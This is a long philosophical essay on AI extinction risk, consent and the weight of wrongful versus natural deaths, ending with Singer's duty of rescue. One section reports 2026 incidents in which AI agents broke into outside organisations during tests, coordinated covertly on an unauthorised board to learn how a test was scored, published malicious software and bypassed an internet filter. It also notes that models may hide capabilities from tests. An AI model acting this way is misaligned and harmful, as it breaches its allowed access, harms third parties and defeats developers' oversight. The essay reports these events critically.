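Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a similar 15% chance of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, though it puts the median forecast for extinction at about 5%, or one bullet in twenty chambers. The comparison is therefore roughly right about the odds, but it is less apt in that a stranger shot at while asleep gains nothing if the chamber is empty, whereas people could benefit from AI if it causes no catastrophe.

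In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks that this difference undermines the comparison. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves dramatically. A superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might cure ageing.

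His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If the technology works, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97%. The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

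Comparing life expectancies also leaves out people's aversion to gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he gives less weight to years added to an already long life, the optimal delay in his model is longer.

Delaying a launch can also make it safer. If safety research cuts the risk of failure by a tenth every year, a year's delay lowers a 50% risk by about 5 percentage points. The average person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying of something else during that year, so waiting is worthwhile. A year's delay lowers a 10% risk by only 1 point, which is too little to justify waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 19%. So even someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive should object to a launch at 50% when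 a safer one is possible within a decade. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The surgery comparison still leaves out the patient's right to refuse. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping man without asking wrongs him, even if the operation is in his interest. The man might not value the extra years as the surgeon does, or might want to wait. An AI developer's decision also affects eight billion people with different life expectancies. Suppose the technology adds 20 years to everyone's life. A woman with 60 years left gains only if the risk of death is below 25%, since (1 − *x*) × 80 must exceed 60. A man with 5 years left gains at any risk below 80%. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick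 and poor people should usually prefer an earlier launch. But at a risk of 40%, a launch that helps the old man shortens the young woman's expected life by 12 years, and averaging their outcomes gives her no reason to accept it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Decker, by contrast, believes that everyone alive would take some risk of death in return for immortality. Neither cites evidence for these predictions. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum version of his paper, Bostrom apparently replied to such criticism by saying that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics and would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered. His paper does show that the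 people at risk might gain a great deal, which the roulette comparison obscures, but it doesn't show that a company is permitted to decide for them.

### Gains for someone other than the people at risk

Even if humans would lose from a gamble, a developer might value what replaces them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay published on 9 September, argues that utilitarian thinking inside AI companies makes the risk of extinction look acceptable. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whichever species enjoys it. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than humans and exist in far greater numbers, a universe full of happy AIs would count as better than one with people in it. The essay calls such beliefs in the industry an insider threat and wants the government to limit their influence. It also quotes Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's estimate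 that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive.

Critch's figures are one researcher's guess. Much of the essay's other evidence is social ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Such ties don't show what anyone would do when faced with the choice. The essay concedes that none of the people it names may endorse extinction.

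Utilitarianism also gives strong reasons for caution. If future people count, their loss makes extinction far worse, and Bostrom notes that, according to his 2003 paper, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His more recent case for speed considers only people alive today. Decker, who wants AI companies to press on, thinks a utilitarian can't say anything categorical about the risk, because the answer depends on what one assumes about the future.

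But the essay is right that happy AIs would give the people at risk no reason to accept their own deaths. On the checklist, a gain to someone else does not compensate them, and that includes a company's profit from the gamble.

### Precautions and the agent incidents of 2026

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and manipulating people, before release. Häggström thinks these tests cannot show that a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation that will arise in use. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. And a company has to run a model internally to test it, which may itself be dangerous.

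In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

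Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents killed nobody, and the agents do not appear to have wanted to hurt anyone. They are weak evidence about whether AI will kill people, but stronger evidence about the developers' precautions, because the companies were trying to confine these systems and failed. In response, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI paused part of its own for two weeks. In September, however, another OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access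 during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause most work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Pausing after an accident is a precaution. A builder who stops work each time a girder falls on the pavement is more careful than one who carries on, but pedestrians can still object that he puts up girders he doesn't know how to secure. To satisfy the precaution condition, a company would have to show that it can contain its present systems before it builds stronger ones, and neither company could show that in the summer of 2026.

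### Consent and public buy-in

Häggström doesn't demand that AI developers get the informed consent a surgeon needs. If everyone affected by a large engineering project had a veto, nearly all technological progress would stop, and so would driving. Hansson thinks anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Philosophers have faced the same problem in debates about geoengineering, which would cool the planet for people who never agreed to it.

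Häggström concludes that developers need collective consent instead. In 2025 he had in mind elections in which well-informed voters could decide about AI risk, and in his reply to Bostrom he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. A worldwide vote fits the problem better, because the leading companies are American and a vote in the United States would leave about 96% of the people at risk without a say. A vote would also be fairer here than in the chemical plant case, since everyone who voted for the risk would bear it too. It would still leave out children and override the minority.

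On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

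Scientific consensus addresses the size of the risk, but the statement would require strong public buy-in even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe. It doesn't define "strong", and few other technologies have needed public support on top of proof of safety. The extra condition makes more sense if the technology would change everyone's life even without an accident. Häggström expects it to disrupt every part of the labour market, and thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent would be an injustice in itself.

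The letter's fifty thousand signatures can't show what eight billion people want, but polls give a slightly better idea. The institute's polling found that only 5% of Americans favoured fast, unregulated development, a figure Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* also mentions. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, according to a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter. The institute was campaigning for a ban and polled only one country, so these numbers need independent confirmation. But a developer who relies on hypothetical consent, as Decker does, has to explain why people would agree to something they seem to reject when asked.

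### Doing, enabling or allowing the deaths

Suppose a company trains an AI system that develops goals nobody intended, and the system kills people. The danger exists only because the company designed, trained and switched on the system, so the company can't easily say that it merely allowed the deaths. Governments come closer to merely allowing them. Russell directed his roulette remark at governments, accusing them of neglecting their duty by letting companies take the risk.

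The company could more plausibly say that it enabled the deaths, as an arms dealer enables a massacre. That description is right when a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a weapon, but less clearly right when the AI acts by itself. If the system is only a complicated machine, the company resembles the person who presses the button on the magician's box, and it does the harm even though it doesn't understand the mechanism. If the system makes its own choices, the company is more like someone who breeds a fighting dog and lets it run loose. Although the dog does the biting, we wouldn't say that its owner merely let a child be bitten.

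Parents also create beings that make their own choices, and they do not kill the people their children murder. But parents usually have no warning that a child will become a murderer, and they cannot inspect his motives or switch him off. An AI company has been warned repeatedly, including by its own staff. It also chooses how to train the system and can stop running it, at least until the system escapes its control. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had built them and set them the test, so Hugging Face could reasonably have asked OpenAI to pay for the damage.

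So whether the company does the harm or enables it depends partly on what kind of thing the AI is. Premise 1 requires only that the company exposes people to the risk, which it does either way. The difference matters more for premise 4. The donor's choice requires that a death from AI count as more than twice as bad as a death from malaria, and this is harder to defend if enabling a death is less serious than causing one.

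### The replacement argument

Many developers would say that if they stopped, someone else would build the same technology, perhaps less carefully. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Russell believes that every head of a leading AI company wants to disarm, but that any who did so alone would lose to competitors and be removed by investors. The threat of dismissal is a weak excuse, since nobody may play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger to keep his job. The claim that competitors would build the technology anyway needs a fuller answer.

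If a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, a company's own release seems to raise nobody's risk. Unruh's example of a woman who swaps one rock on a bridge for an identical one, and so puts nobody in more danger, gives this view some support.

But if this defence works for one company, it works for all. Suppose five companies are each ready to build a system that might kill everyone. Each can truthfully say that the other four would go ahead without it, so none adds to the risk, although together they create all of it. To avoid this result, an agent's baseline has to leave out wrongs that others would commit in her place. The rock on the bridge is different because it is already there, and no further wrong is needed for it to fall.

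A company's claim to be safer than its competitors is more serious, because a safer company might reduce the risk. The benefit depends on whether it replaces a reckless company or joins it. Suppose a reckless company would build a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a careful one could build its own with a 15% chance. If the careful company replaces the reckless one, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. If both build, and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.85, or 32%. The careful company would then reduce the total risk only if it also got its rival's risk down from 20% to below about 6%.

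Judging by history, a new AI company often joins the race without replacing a competitor. Häggström recounts that DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI were founded out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about. Häggström grants that fear of rivals helps explain the race but denies that it excuses anyone, and he compares the companies' behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. *Complicity of safety researchers and funders in AI development* discusses people who join a company to make it safer.

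Anthropic's safety policy shows how this reasoning can weaken a commitment. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The revised policy drops that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that a company without a lead that pauses alone may simply lose its place to a rival. Bostrom also thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the front-runner uses up its own lead, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current leader's advantage, whoever that is, at a few months. Under the new policy, Anthropic's commitment to pause would therefore be weakest when competition was closest.

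A close race may be a reason to seek a joint pause, even if it is a bad time to stop alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between rival countries and finds that a joint pause is rational when they are nearly level, provided that the possible catastrophe outweighs what they expect to gain from racing. The model concerns states, not companies, and real governments may misjudge both the risk and each other.

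If a developer sincerely claims to continue only because others would take its place, it has no reason to oppose a rule that stops everyone at once, and it should be willing to spend money and influence to get one. A company that lobbies against such a rule must have some other reason for continuing, and it has to justify that reason to the people it puts at risk.

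## Whether preventing a wrong matters more than preventing a natural harm

Two people are drowning in a river, one who slipped in and one whom a stranger pushed. A woman on the bridge can save only one of them. Premise 4 of the argument from wrongful risk implies that she has much stronger reason to save the one who was pushed. Some people would lean slightly that way, and others would toss a coin. Hardly anyone would let two people who slipped drown in order to save one who was pushed, yet the donor who prefers the AI grant gives up 200 lives to save 100.

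Doggett (2020), in *Letting Others Do Wrong*, adapts a similar case from Jeff McMahan. A murderer is about to push ten people off a cliff, and at another cliff falling rocks are about to crush ten others. A bystander can save only one group. Doggett thinks the bystander may save either group and has the same reason to save each. Someone who would favour the murderer's victims can measure how strongly by adding people under the rocks. If the bystander should save the people under the rocks once there are eleven of them, a wrongful death counts for less than 1.1 times as much as a natural one. The donor needs it to count for more than twice as much. The bystander would then have to save the ten from the murderer and leave twenty people to the rocks, or 24 if the donor can buy nets at the price of the Congo grant.

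The bystander at the cliff can prevent a wrong, but the woman with the rope can only rescue the victim, because the stranger at the river has already pushed him. Segev's *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?* treats preventing a wrong and rescuing its victim as separate questions, and work on AI risk includes both. A campaign that stops a company from building a dangerous system prevents a wrong, while research on how to survive an attack by such a system protects the victims.

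### What a constraint asks of bystanders

Someone can accept a constraint against killing without accepting premise 4, because the constraint covers only the agent's own conduct. It forbids her to kill even when doing so would stop two other people from committing murder.

Segev points out that a constraint is consistent with two possibilities. A bystander may have no reason to stop other people's violations, or she may have a reason that is too weak to justify committing a violation herself. So a donor who accepts a constraint still doesn't know whether the wrongfulness of AI development gives her an additional reason to oppose it.

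Doggett goes further and denies that wrongdoing as such ever requires a bystander to step in. His friend Bob shouldn't lie to his mother about trivial things, but Doggett may let him. A man who lets a friend abuse a child, however, does wrong. Doggett's explanation is that letting someone do wrong is itself wrong only when there is a victim whom the bystander owes protection. She would owe the victim the same protection against a tiger, which does nothing wrong. On this view, what matters is whom the donor owes protection, whether or not the threat involves wrongdoing.

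### Wrongs that save more lives than they cost

The philosophers who have looked most closely at preventing wrongs mostly discuss optimific wrongs, an unusual kind in which the wrong act has the best available results. Most people think that some acts are like this. For example, a man may be about to push a hiker off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, because the hiker's body will stop it before it kills five people. *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (Mogensen 2015) cites an online survey in which only 11% of participants thought that pushing someone in this kind of case was permissible. Mogensen asks whether a bystander who could easily prevent the push should do so.

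Mogensen compares this with a second case, in which the hiker is already lying on the track and nobody has wronged him. The bystander can pull him clear, but then the trolley will kill the five. Mogensen thinks it would be wrong to do this, which means she may leave him there. If she does, she allows one death so that five people live, just as she does if she lets the man push the hiker. So it seems that she may let the man push him too. Mogensen argues that the only way to resist this conclusion is to hold that people have some reason to prevent any wrong act beyond their reasons to protect its victims from harm. He is drawn to the intuition that she should stop the man, but he thinks it is a mistake to value preventing wrongs in this way.

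Sinclair (2016), in *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, defends the Wrong-Preventing Principle, his name for the idea that Mogensen rejects. He also suggests that it may be wrong to leave the hiker on the track. He objects mainly to the bystander's reason for doing nothing. If she stands back so that the hiker's death will save the five, she supports that death and makes the hiker part of her plan. Sinclair concludes that in key cases it is wrong for her to stand back for that reason, although he concedes that people do not generally act wrongly by failing to prevent optimific wrongs.

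Another reply starts from what the five are entitled to. The Means Principle forbids using people as tools without their consent. *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs* (2018) applies it to a man asleep on the track whose body will stop the trolley. The five have no right to use him as a shield, so he may get up, and other people may wake him or move him. This explains why a bystander may intervene, but premise 4 requires a strong reason to intervene, not just permission.

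Segev finds the problem harder than either side suggests. Most people think that someone should stop the push. But the usual explanations of why the push is wrong, such as that it does harm or uses a person as a means, do not imply that a bystander who lets it happen acts wrongly. They even seem to imply that it would be wrong for her to interfere, since the push would save five people. The intuition also varies between cases. Suppose a man diverts a trolley away from five people and towards his enemy only because he wants the enemy dead. Some philosophers think his motive makes the act wrong, yet few would stop him. Nor would many people harm somebody, even mildly, to prevent a harmless lie. Segev offers no solution and suggests that the puzzle might even count against the existence of wrongs with good results.

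Lohmar (2025), in *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, adds that people should not prevent immoral acts by immoral means, and argues that this rules out an extra duty to prevent immoral acts. He suggests that a duty such as the duty not to kill works by weakening the reasons for the act it forbids. Saving the five then counts for less when it comes from killing the hiker, so ordinary concern for the hiker may be enough to justify stopping the push.

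### From the footbridge to equal harms

An AI catastrophe would not bring about the best outcome, since it would kill everyone and save nobody. The bystander at the footbridge has a reason to let the push happen, because it would save five lives. The donor has no such reason to let AI developers kill people, and Mogensen's argument doesn't excuse her for ignoring the danger. Sinclair's criticism doesn't apply to her either if she buys bed nets, because she doesn't rely on anyone's death from AI to save the children.

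The disagreement about the Wrong-Preventing Principle carries over. If Mogensen is right, the grant scores 100 however wrongful the risk is. Otherwise, its score depends on how much weight the extra reason to prevent a wrong has, and the footbridge case at first seems to show that the weight is large. Suppose the bystander should stop the push even though five people will then die. If that is because a wrongful death counts for more than a natural one, it must count for more than five times as much, which is over twice what the donor needs.

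But the same weight gives an absurd result at the cliffs, where the bystander would have to save ten people from the murderer rather than fifty from the rocks. So if stopping the push is right, the reason is probably not that every wrongful death has a high weight. Lohmar's explanation avoids the problem because it reduces the value of saving the five and leaves the hiker's death with its ordinary importance. The reply about entitlement also concerns the five and what they may claim. Neither explanation lowers the value of saving the children under the nets, whose survival doesn't depend on anyone's murder.

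Work that slows AI down might delay new medicines, and a donor would normally subtract those losses from the AI grant's score. Lohmar's idea might also justify subtracting less if the medicines would come from a wrongful gamble. But this cannot raise the score to 200, because the assumed 100 lives already leave such losses out.

Segev also tests harms of nearly the same size. A rescuer can prevent one person from losing an arm to an attacker, or another from losing an arm and a finger in an accident. Segev thinks the rescuer should prevent the accident. If so, any extra reason to prevent the attack is weaker than the reason to save a finger. But the extra reason might grow with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it is negligible for an arm and large for a killing. The case of the twenty people under the rocks is a better test of that, and most people would probably still save the twenty.

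### Reasons to give wrongs extra weight

A person's right not to be killed is a claim against the potential killer, so it doesn't by itself give everyone else a stronger reason to protect her. A bystander who fails to help breaches only the weaker claim to assistance, which the child with malaria also has. Segev argues that appealing to a special right to protection from wrongdoers restates the intuition without justifying it. He adds that a victim's right to defend herself doesn't automatically give her a right to other people's help, since she is permitted to resist partly because her own life is at stake.

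Disrespect is a more promising reason to give wrongs extra weight. A company that gambles with people's lives treats them as if they hardly mattered, and a mosquito doesn't. On this view, the grant spares people an insult as well as a danger. Suppose the grant has a 1 in 8 million chance of stopping a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, which cuts the risk of extinction by the assumed 1 in 80 million. In expectation it spares 1,000 people the gamble, 100 of whom would have died. The grant matches the nets only if sparing those 1,000 people the insult is worth as much as saving another 100 lives. The insult of a 10% gamble would then be as bad as a further 10% chance of death, so people should prefer a 19% chance of dying in an accident to a 10% chance of dying in the gamble.

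Few people would choose the 19%. Their preferences may not settle what others owe them, because a person can wrong someone who doesn't mind. But the donor is supposed to fund the grant for the sake of the people at risk, so it would be odd to protect them from the danger they fear less. Also, if the grant makes a reckless project slightly safer without stopping it, the developers still gamble with the same eight billion people, so the grant removes very little of the disrespect.

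The political theorist Judith Shklar, in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), examined the difference between injustice and misfortune. Both call for sympathy and relief, but an injustice also calls for anger and reform. Shklar thought that citizens who look away from an injustice they could stop are passively unjust, an idea she took from Cicero. A donor who ignores reckless AI developers might then be unjust, whereas one who ignores malaria is only ungenerous.

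Shklar's own account makes this contrast hard to maintain. She argued that people draw the line between injustice and misfortune partly to suit themselves, and that those in power often call a disaster bad luck when they could have prevented it. An earthquake is natural, but a school may collapse in one because an inspector took a bribe. Malaria is natural, but governments have known for decades how to prevent most deaths from it, so a child who dies for lack of a bed net may also suffer an injustice. Even where the line is clear, it mainly shows what kind of response a death calls for. Someone can be angrier about a murder than about a drowning without thinking that preventing one murder takes priority over saving two swimmers from drowning.

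One practical argument for giving priority to preventing wrongs is that stopping one wrongdoer can discourage others. Segev also notes that crime makes people more anxious than accidents do, which might justify spending more to prevent it. These are good reasons, but they concern further harms that a careful estimate of the grant's effect should already include. If a campaign against one AI company makes its rivals more cautious, it reduces the risk by more than it first seemed to, and the donor should raise her estimate of lives saved. She should lower it if another company takes over the abandoned project. Natural threats can also respond to interference, as when mosquitoes evolve resistance to insecticide. Punishment, however, cannot deter anyone after an extinction, because nobody would be left.

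A last argument is that people share responsibility for enforcing rights. Rights do little good if nobody enforces them, so people plausibly owe one another courts and regulators, and a donor who funds work on AI regulation may be filling a gap that governments have left. The Broker's *Humanitarian intervention the elephant in the room* distinguishes several grounds for a comparable duty to intervene when a government attacks its own people. These include the good results of intervening, the victims' own rights, and a duty to counteract injustice even though the victims have no right to demand help. The last of these comes closest to premise 4, because it makes injustice itself the reason to act.

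But people also share a duty to maintain fire brigades and vaccination programmes, and few would prevent one murder by running an ambulance service so badly that two patients die. A shared duty normally requires each person to contribute a fair share. That might be a good reason for the donor to give some of her million to AI regulation, but it does not follow that she should give all of it.

Sinclair mentions in a note that people who do wrong may harm themselves morally, which would be a further reason to stop them. Segev considers a similar idea, that people should care about one another's moral records. He finds it doubtful, because someone should stop the push even if a third party has forced the man to do it, and in that case his record is hardly at stake. If the idea does have force, it is a reason to persuade developers that they are acting wrongly rather than to block them, since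 being blocked does not make a person any better. But it would be strange to let 100 more children die in order to improve the characters of a few executives.

### What the break-even weight means for the donor

None of these arguments makes a weight of 2 look plausible. Disrespect and shared enforcement may justify a small bonus, perhaps enough to break a tie between the swimmers, but it would rarely decide between causes. With a weight of *w* on wrongful deaths, the grant beats the nets if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 40*w* million. At a weight of 1.1 the threshold is 1 in 44 million, compared with 1 in 40 million when wrongs get no extra weight. The bonus therefore matters only to a donor whose estimate falls between those two figures, and nobody can estimate the effect of a safety grant that precisely. A donor who believes that her million cuts the risk by 1 in a million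 should fund AI safety whether or not anyone is acting wrongly.

The break-even weight rises if only part of the grant prevents wrongdoing. Suppose half of its expected benefit comes from stopping dangerous projects and half from protecting people against systems that companies build anyway. If only the first half gets the extra weight, the grant scores 50 + 50*w*, which reaches 200 at a weight of 3.

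### Whether deaths from poverty are natural

So far the comparison has treated malaria deaths as natural. The philosopher Thomas Pogge disputes this for poverty in general. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) he argues that rich countries not only fail to help the poor but also harm them, by designing and upholding international rules that predictably keep people in severe poverty when better rules are available.

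Pogge's best-known examples concern who may act in a country's name. Any group that seizes power can sell the country's oil and minerals, and buyers abroad become the legal owners. The group can also borrow money that later governments must repay. These rules reward coups and help dictators pay their armies, and Pogge thinks they help explain why many resource-rich countries stay poor. He also criticises trade rules that protect farmers in rich countries and patent rules that keep new medicines expensive. In his view, citizens of rich democracies share responsibility because their governments negotiate the rules on their behalf.

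Mathias Risse, among others, objects that poor people live longer and have higher incomes than their ancestors did two centuries ago, so the global order seems to have helped them. Pogge replies that the right comparison is with how they would fare under fairer rules that rich countries could adopt. Slave owners harm their slaves even if the slaves live better than their grandparents did. Pogge's standard seems right in general, but it makes the harm hard to measure, because nobody knows how many children would die of malaria under the rules he prefers. Malaria killed people long before there was a world trade system, and domestic government and climate also affect how many die now. Pogge's argument works better for a country whose ruler lives off oil sales than for malaria.

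The argument changes the donor's calculation even if only some malaria deaths count as wrongful. Let *p* be the wrongful share of the deaths that nets prevent. The nets then score 200(1 − *p*) + 200*pw*, and the grant still scores 100*w* if all the deaths it prevents are wrongful. The two scores are equal when *w* = 2(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*). The break-even weight rises from 2 to 3 if a quarter of the malaria deaths are wrongful, and to 6 if 40% are. If half or more are wrongful, the grant scores lower at any weight, because the nets prevent at least as many wrongful deaths and more deaths overall.

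Pogge's view could also favour the nets because a donor in a rich country may herself belong to the group that harms the poor. Reasons to make up for one's own wrongs are normally stronger than reasons to prevent other people's. A driver who has hit a cyclist, for example, must help him before she helps a stranger with the same injury. If Pogge is right, the nets are partly compensation that the donor owes. However, her share of the blame for global trade rules is tiny, so this may not add much to her reason to protect any particular child.

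### The 2025 cuts to US aid

In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid and ordered many of the organisations it funded to stop work. In March it announced that it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency. The agency closed in July. If withdrawing help counts as doing harm, many of the resulting deaths are not natural harms either.

By McMahan's reasoning about the firefighter who moves his own net, the US let people die when it stopped its aid, because it had funded the clinics itself and patients still needed new supplies every month. But people had come to rely on this aid. Health ministries that might otherwise have hired their own staff had built their services around it, and some food and medicine that the US had already bought sat in warehouses. A surgeon may decline to take a patient, but if she walks out halfway through the operation, when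 no other surgeon can come in time, she leaves him worse off than if she had never started. Ending the programmes with two years' notice would probably have counted as allowing deaths, but ending them within weeks was closer to doing harm, at least to patients who could have found other care with more warning.

The most widely cited estimate of the deaths comes from Cavalcanti and colleagues' *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions and projecting the effects of defunding on mortality up to 2030* (*The Lancet*, 2025). They compared death rates in 133 countries and territories that received different amounts of USAID money per person between 2001 and 2021, adjusting for differences in income, population and health care, and concluded that the agency had prevented about 92 million deaths. They then simulated the cuts and projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with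 an uncertainty range of roughly 8 to 20 million. More than 4.5 million of the 14 million would be children under five. The US didn't distribute its money at random, so countries that received more may have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, worked in the opposite direction in *How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?* (2025). They divided US spending on HIV, vaccines, tuberculosis, malaria and emergency relief by the estimated cost of saving a life in each field. They estimated that this aid saves about 3.3 million lives a year, some 290,000 of them through malaria programmes. The *Lancet* figure works out at about 4.4 million a year. Kenny and Sandefur later estimated the toll of the cuts at roughly 500,000 to 1 million lives a year, fewer than if all US aid had ended, because the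 US government kept some of the most effective programmes.

In 2026 the research group behind the *Lancet* study published a projection in *The Lancet Global Health* that covered aid from all donor countries. The group estimated about 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if recent cuts continue, and more than 22 million if donors cut much more deeply. These are forecasts from models, since many poor countries do not register most deaths. The household surveys that researchers use to measure child mortality there also lost their USAID funding in 2025, so a direct count may take years.

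A donor who buys bed nets for a district that lost its American funding is protecting children from a danger created by an act that has already happened. If only preventing a wrongful act carries extra moral weight, buying the nets doesn't qualify, though a campaign to persuade Congress to restore the money might. If rescuing the victims of a wrong also carries extra weight, protecting some of these children has the same claim to it as protecting the people whom AI developers put at risk.

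## The duty of easy rescue, from a drowning child to a possible catastrophe

Peter Singer's case for helping people in poverty does not depend on what put them in danger. When he wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* in November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. He made no distinction between the victims of the war and those of the storm. His concern was that rich countries could help and mostly didn't. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million.

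The argument from rescue takes its main premise from Peter Singer's essay. The essay later inspired the founders of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, according to the organisation's page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, which includes the full text.

### Singer's argument in two strengths

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
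2. If someone can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent a great deal of this suffering and death by giving money, without sacrificing anything comparable.

Therefore they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

Singer illustrates premise 2 with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little and the child's death would be very bad. Some people hold that our only duty is to do no harm, so helping is generous but never required. The study guide *Peter Singer Famine Affluence and Morality* argues that the pond case makes this view very hard to believe. Most deontologists agree and accept some duty of easy rescue.

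They disagree about how far the duty goes. Premise 2 is the strong version of Singer's principle, which requires a donor to keep giving until another pound would cause her and her family about as much suffering as it would prevent. Singer also offered a moderate version, under which people must prevent very bad things if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Course notes from Pomona College point out that this exception applies at a much lower level of sacrifice. Singer thought that even the moderate version would transform rich societies, since hardly anyone sacrifices anything significant by wearing last year's coat instead of buying a new one.

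Taken literally, the moderate version is too weak. A promise to meet a friend for lunch has some moral significance, but nobody may let a child drown to keep it. The strong version asks more than most deontologists accept. The duty of easy rescue lies in between, and requires people to prevent serious harm when the sacrifice is small compared with the harm. How much of the donor's million it covers depends on what she has left. If she owns 10 billion dollars, it covers the whole million, because giving it up is as small a sacrifice for her as muddying her clothes to save the child, but if the million is her life savings, it covers only part.

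Even the strong version of Singer's principle allows for constraints, because he counts doing "something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice. The principle therefore doesn't require anyone to rob a bank to feed refugees.

Singer drew two further conclusions that many people find harder to accept. Distance makes no moral difference in itself, and neither does the number of other people who could help. Someone at the pond can't excuse himself by pointing to bystanders who are doing nothing. A more careful excuse is that if everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so he owes only £5. Singer answers that this would follow only if the others actually gave their £5, and they won't. (*Whether AI developers or philanthropists should pay for AI safety* discusses whether anyone must take up a share that others leave unpaid.)

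### Unger's cases

Most people still react differently to the pond and to a charity appeal. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger tried to show that no real difference between them justifies this. In one of his cases, a driver finds a man with a badly cut leg by a country road. The man will lose the leg unless the driver takes him to hospital, but his blood would ruin the seats of the driver's vintage car, and repairs would cost more than 5,000 dollars. In another, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF that asks for 100 dollars to save more than thirty children. Most people condemn the driver who leaves the man and excuse the person who ignores the letter, although helping would cost the driver fifty times as much and save only one leg.

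Unger's estimate of the cost of saving a child's life was far too low. At 5,000 dollars a life, a 100-dollar donation prevents about a fiftieth of a death. But the puzzle remains, because the same 5,000 dollars could save either a leg or a life, and most people would still say we are required only to save the leg.

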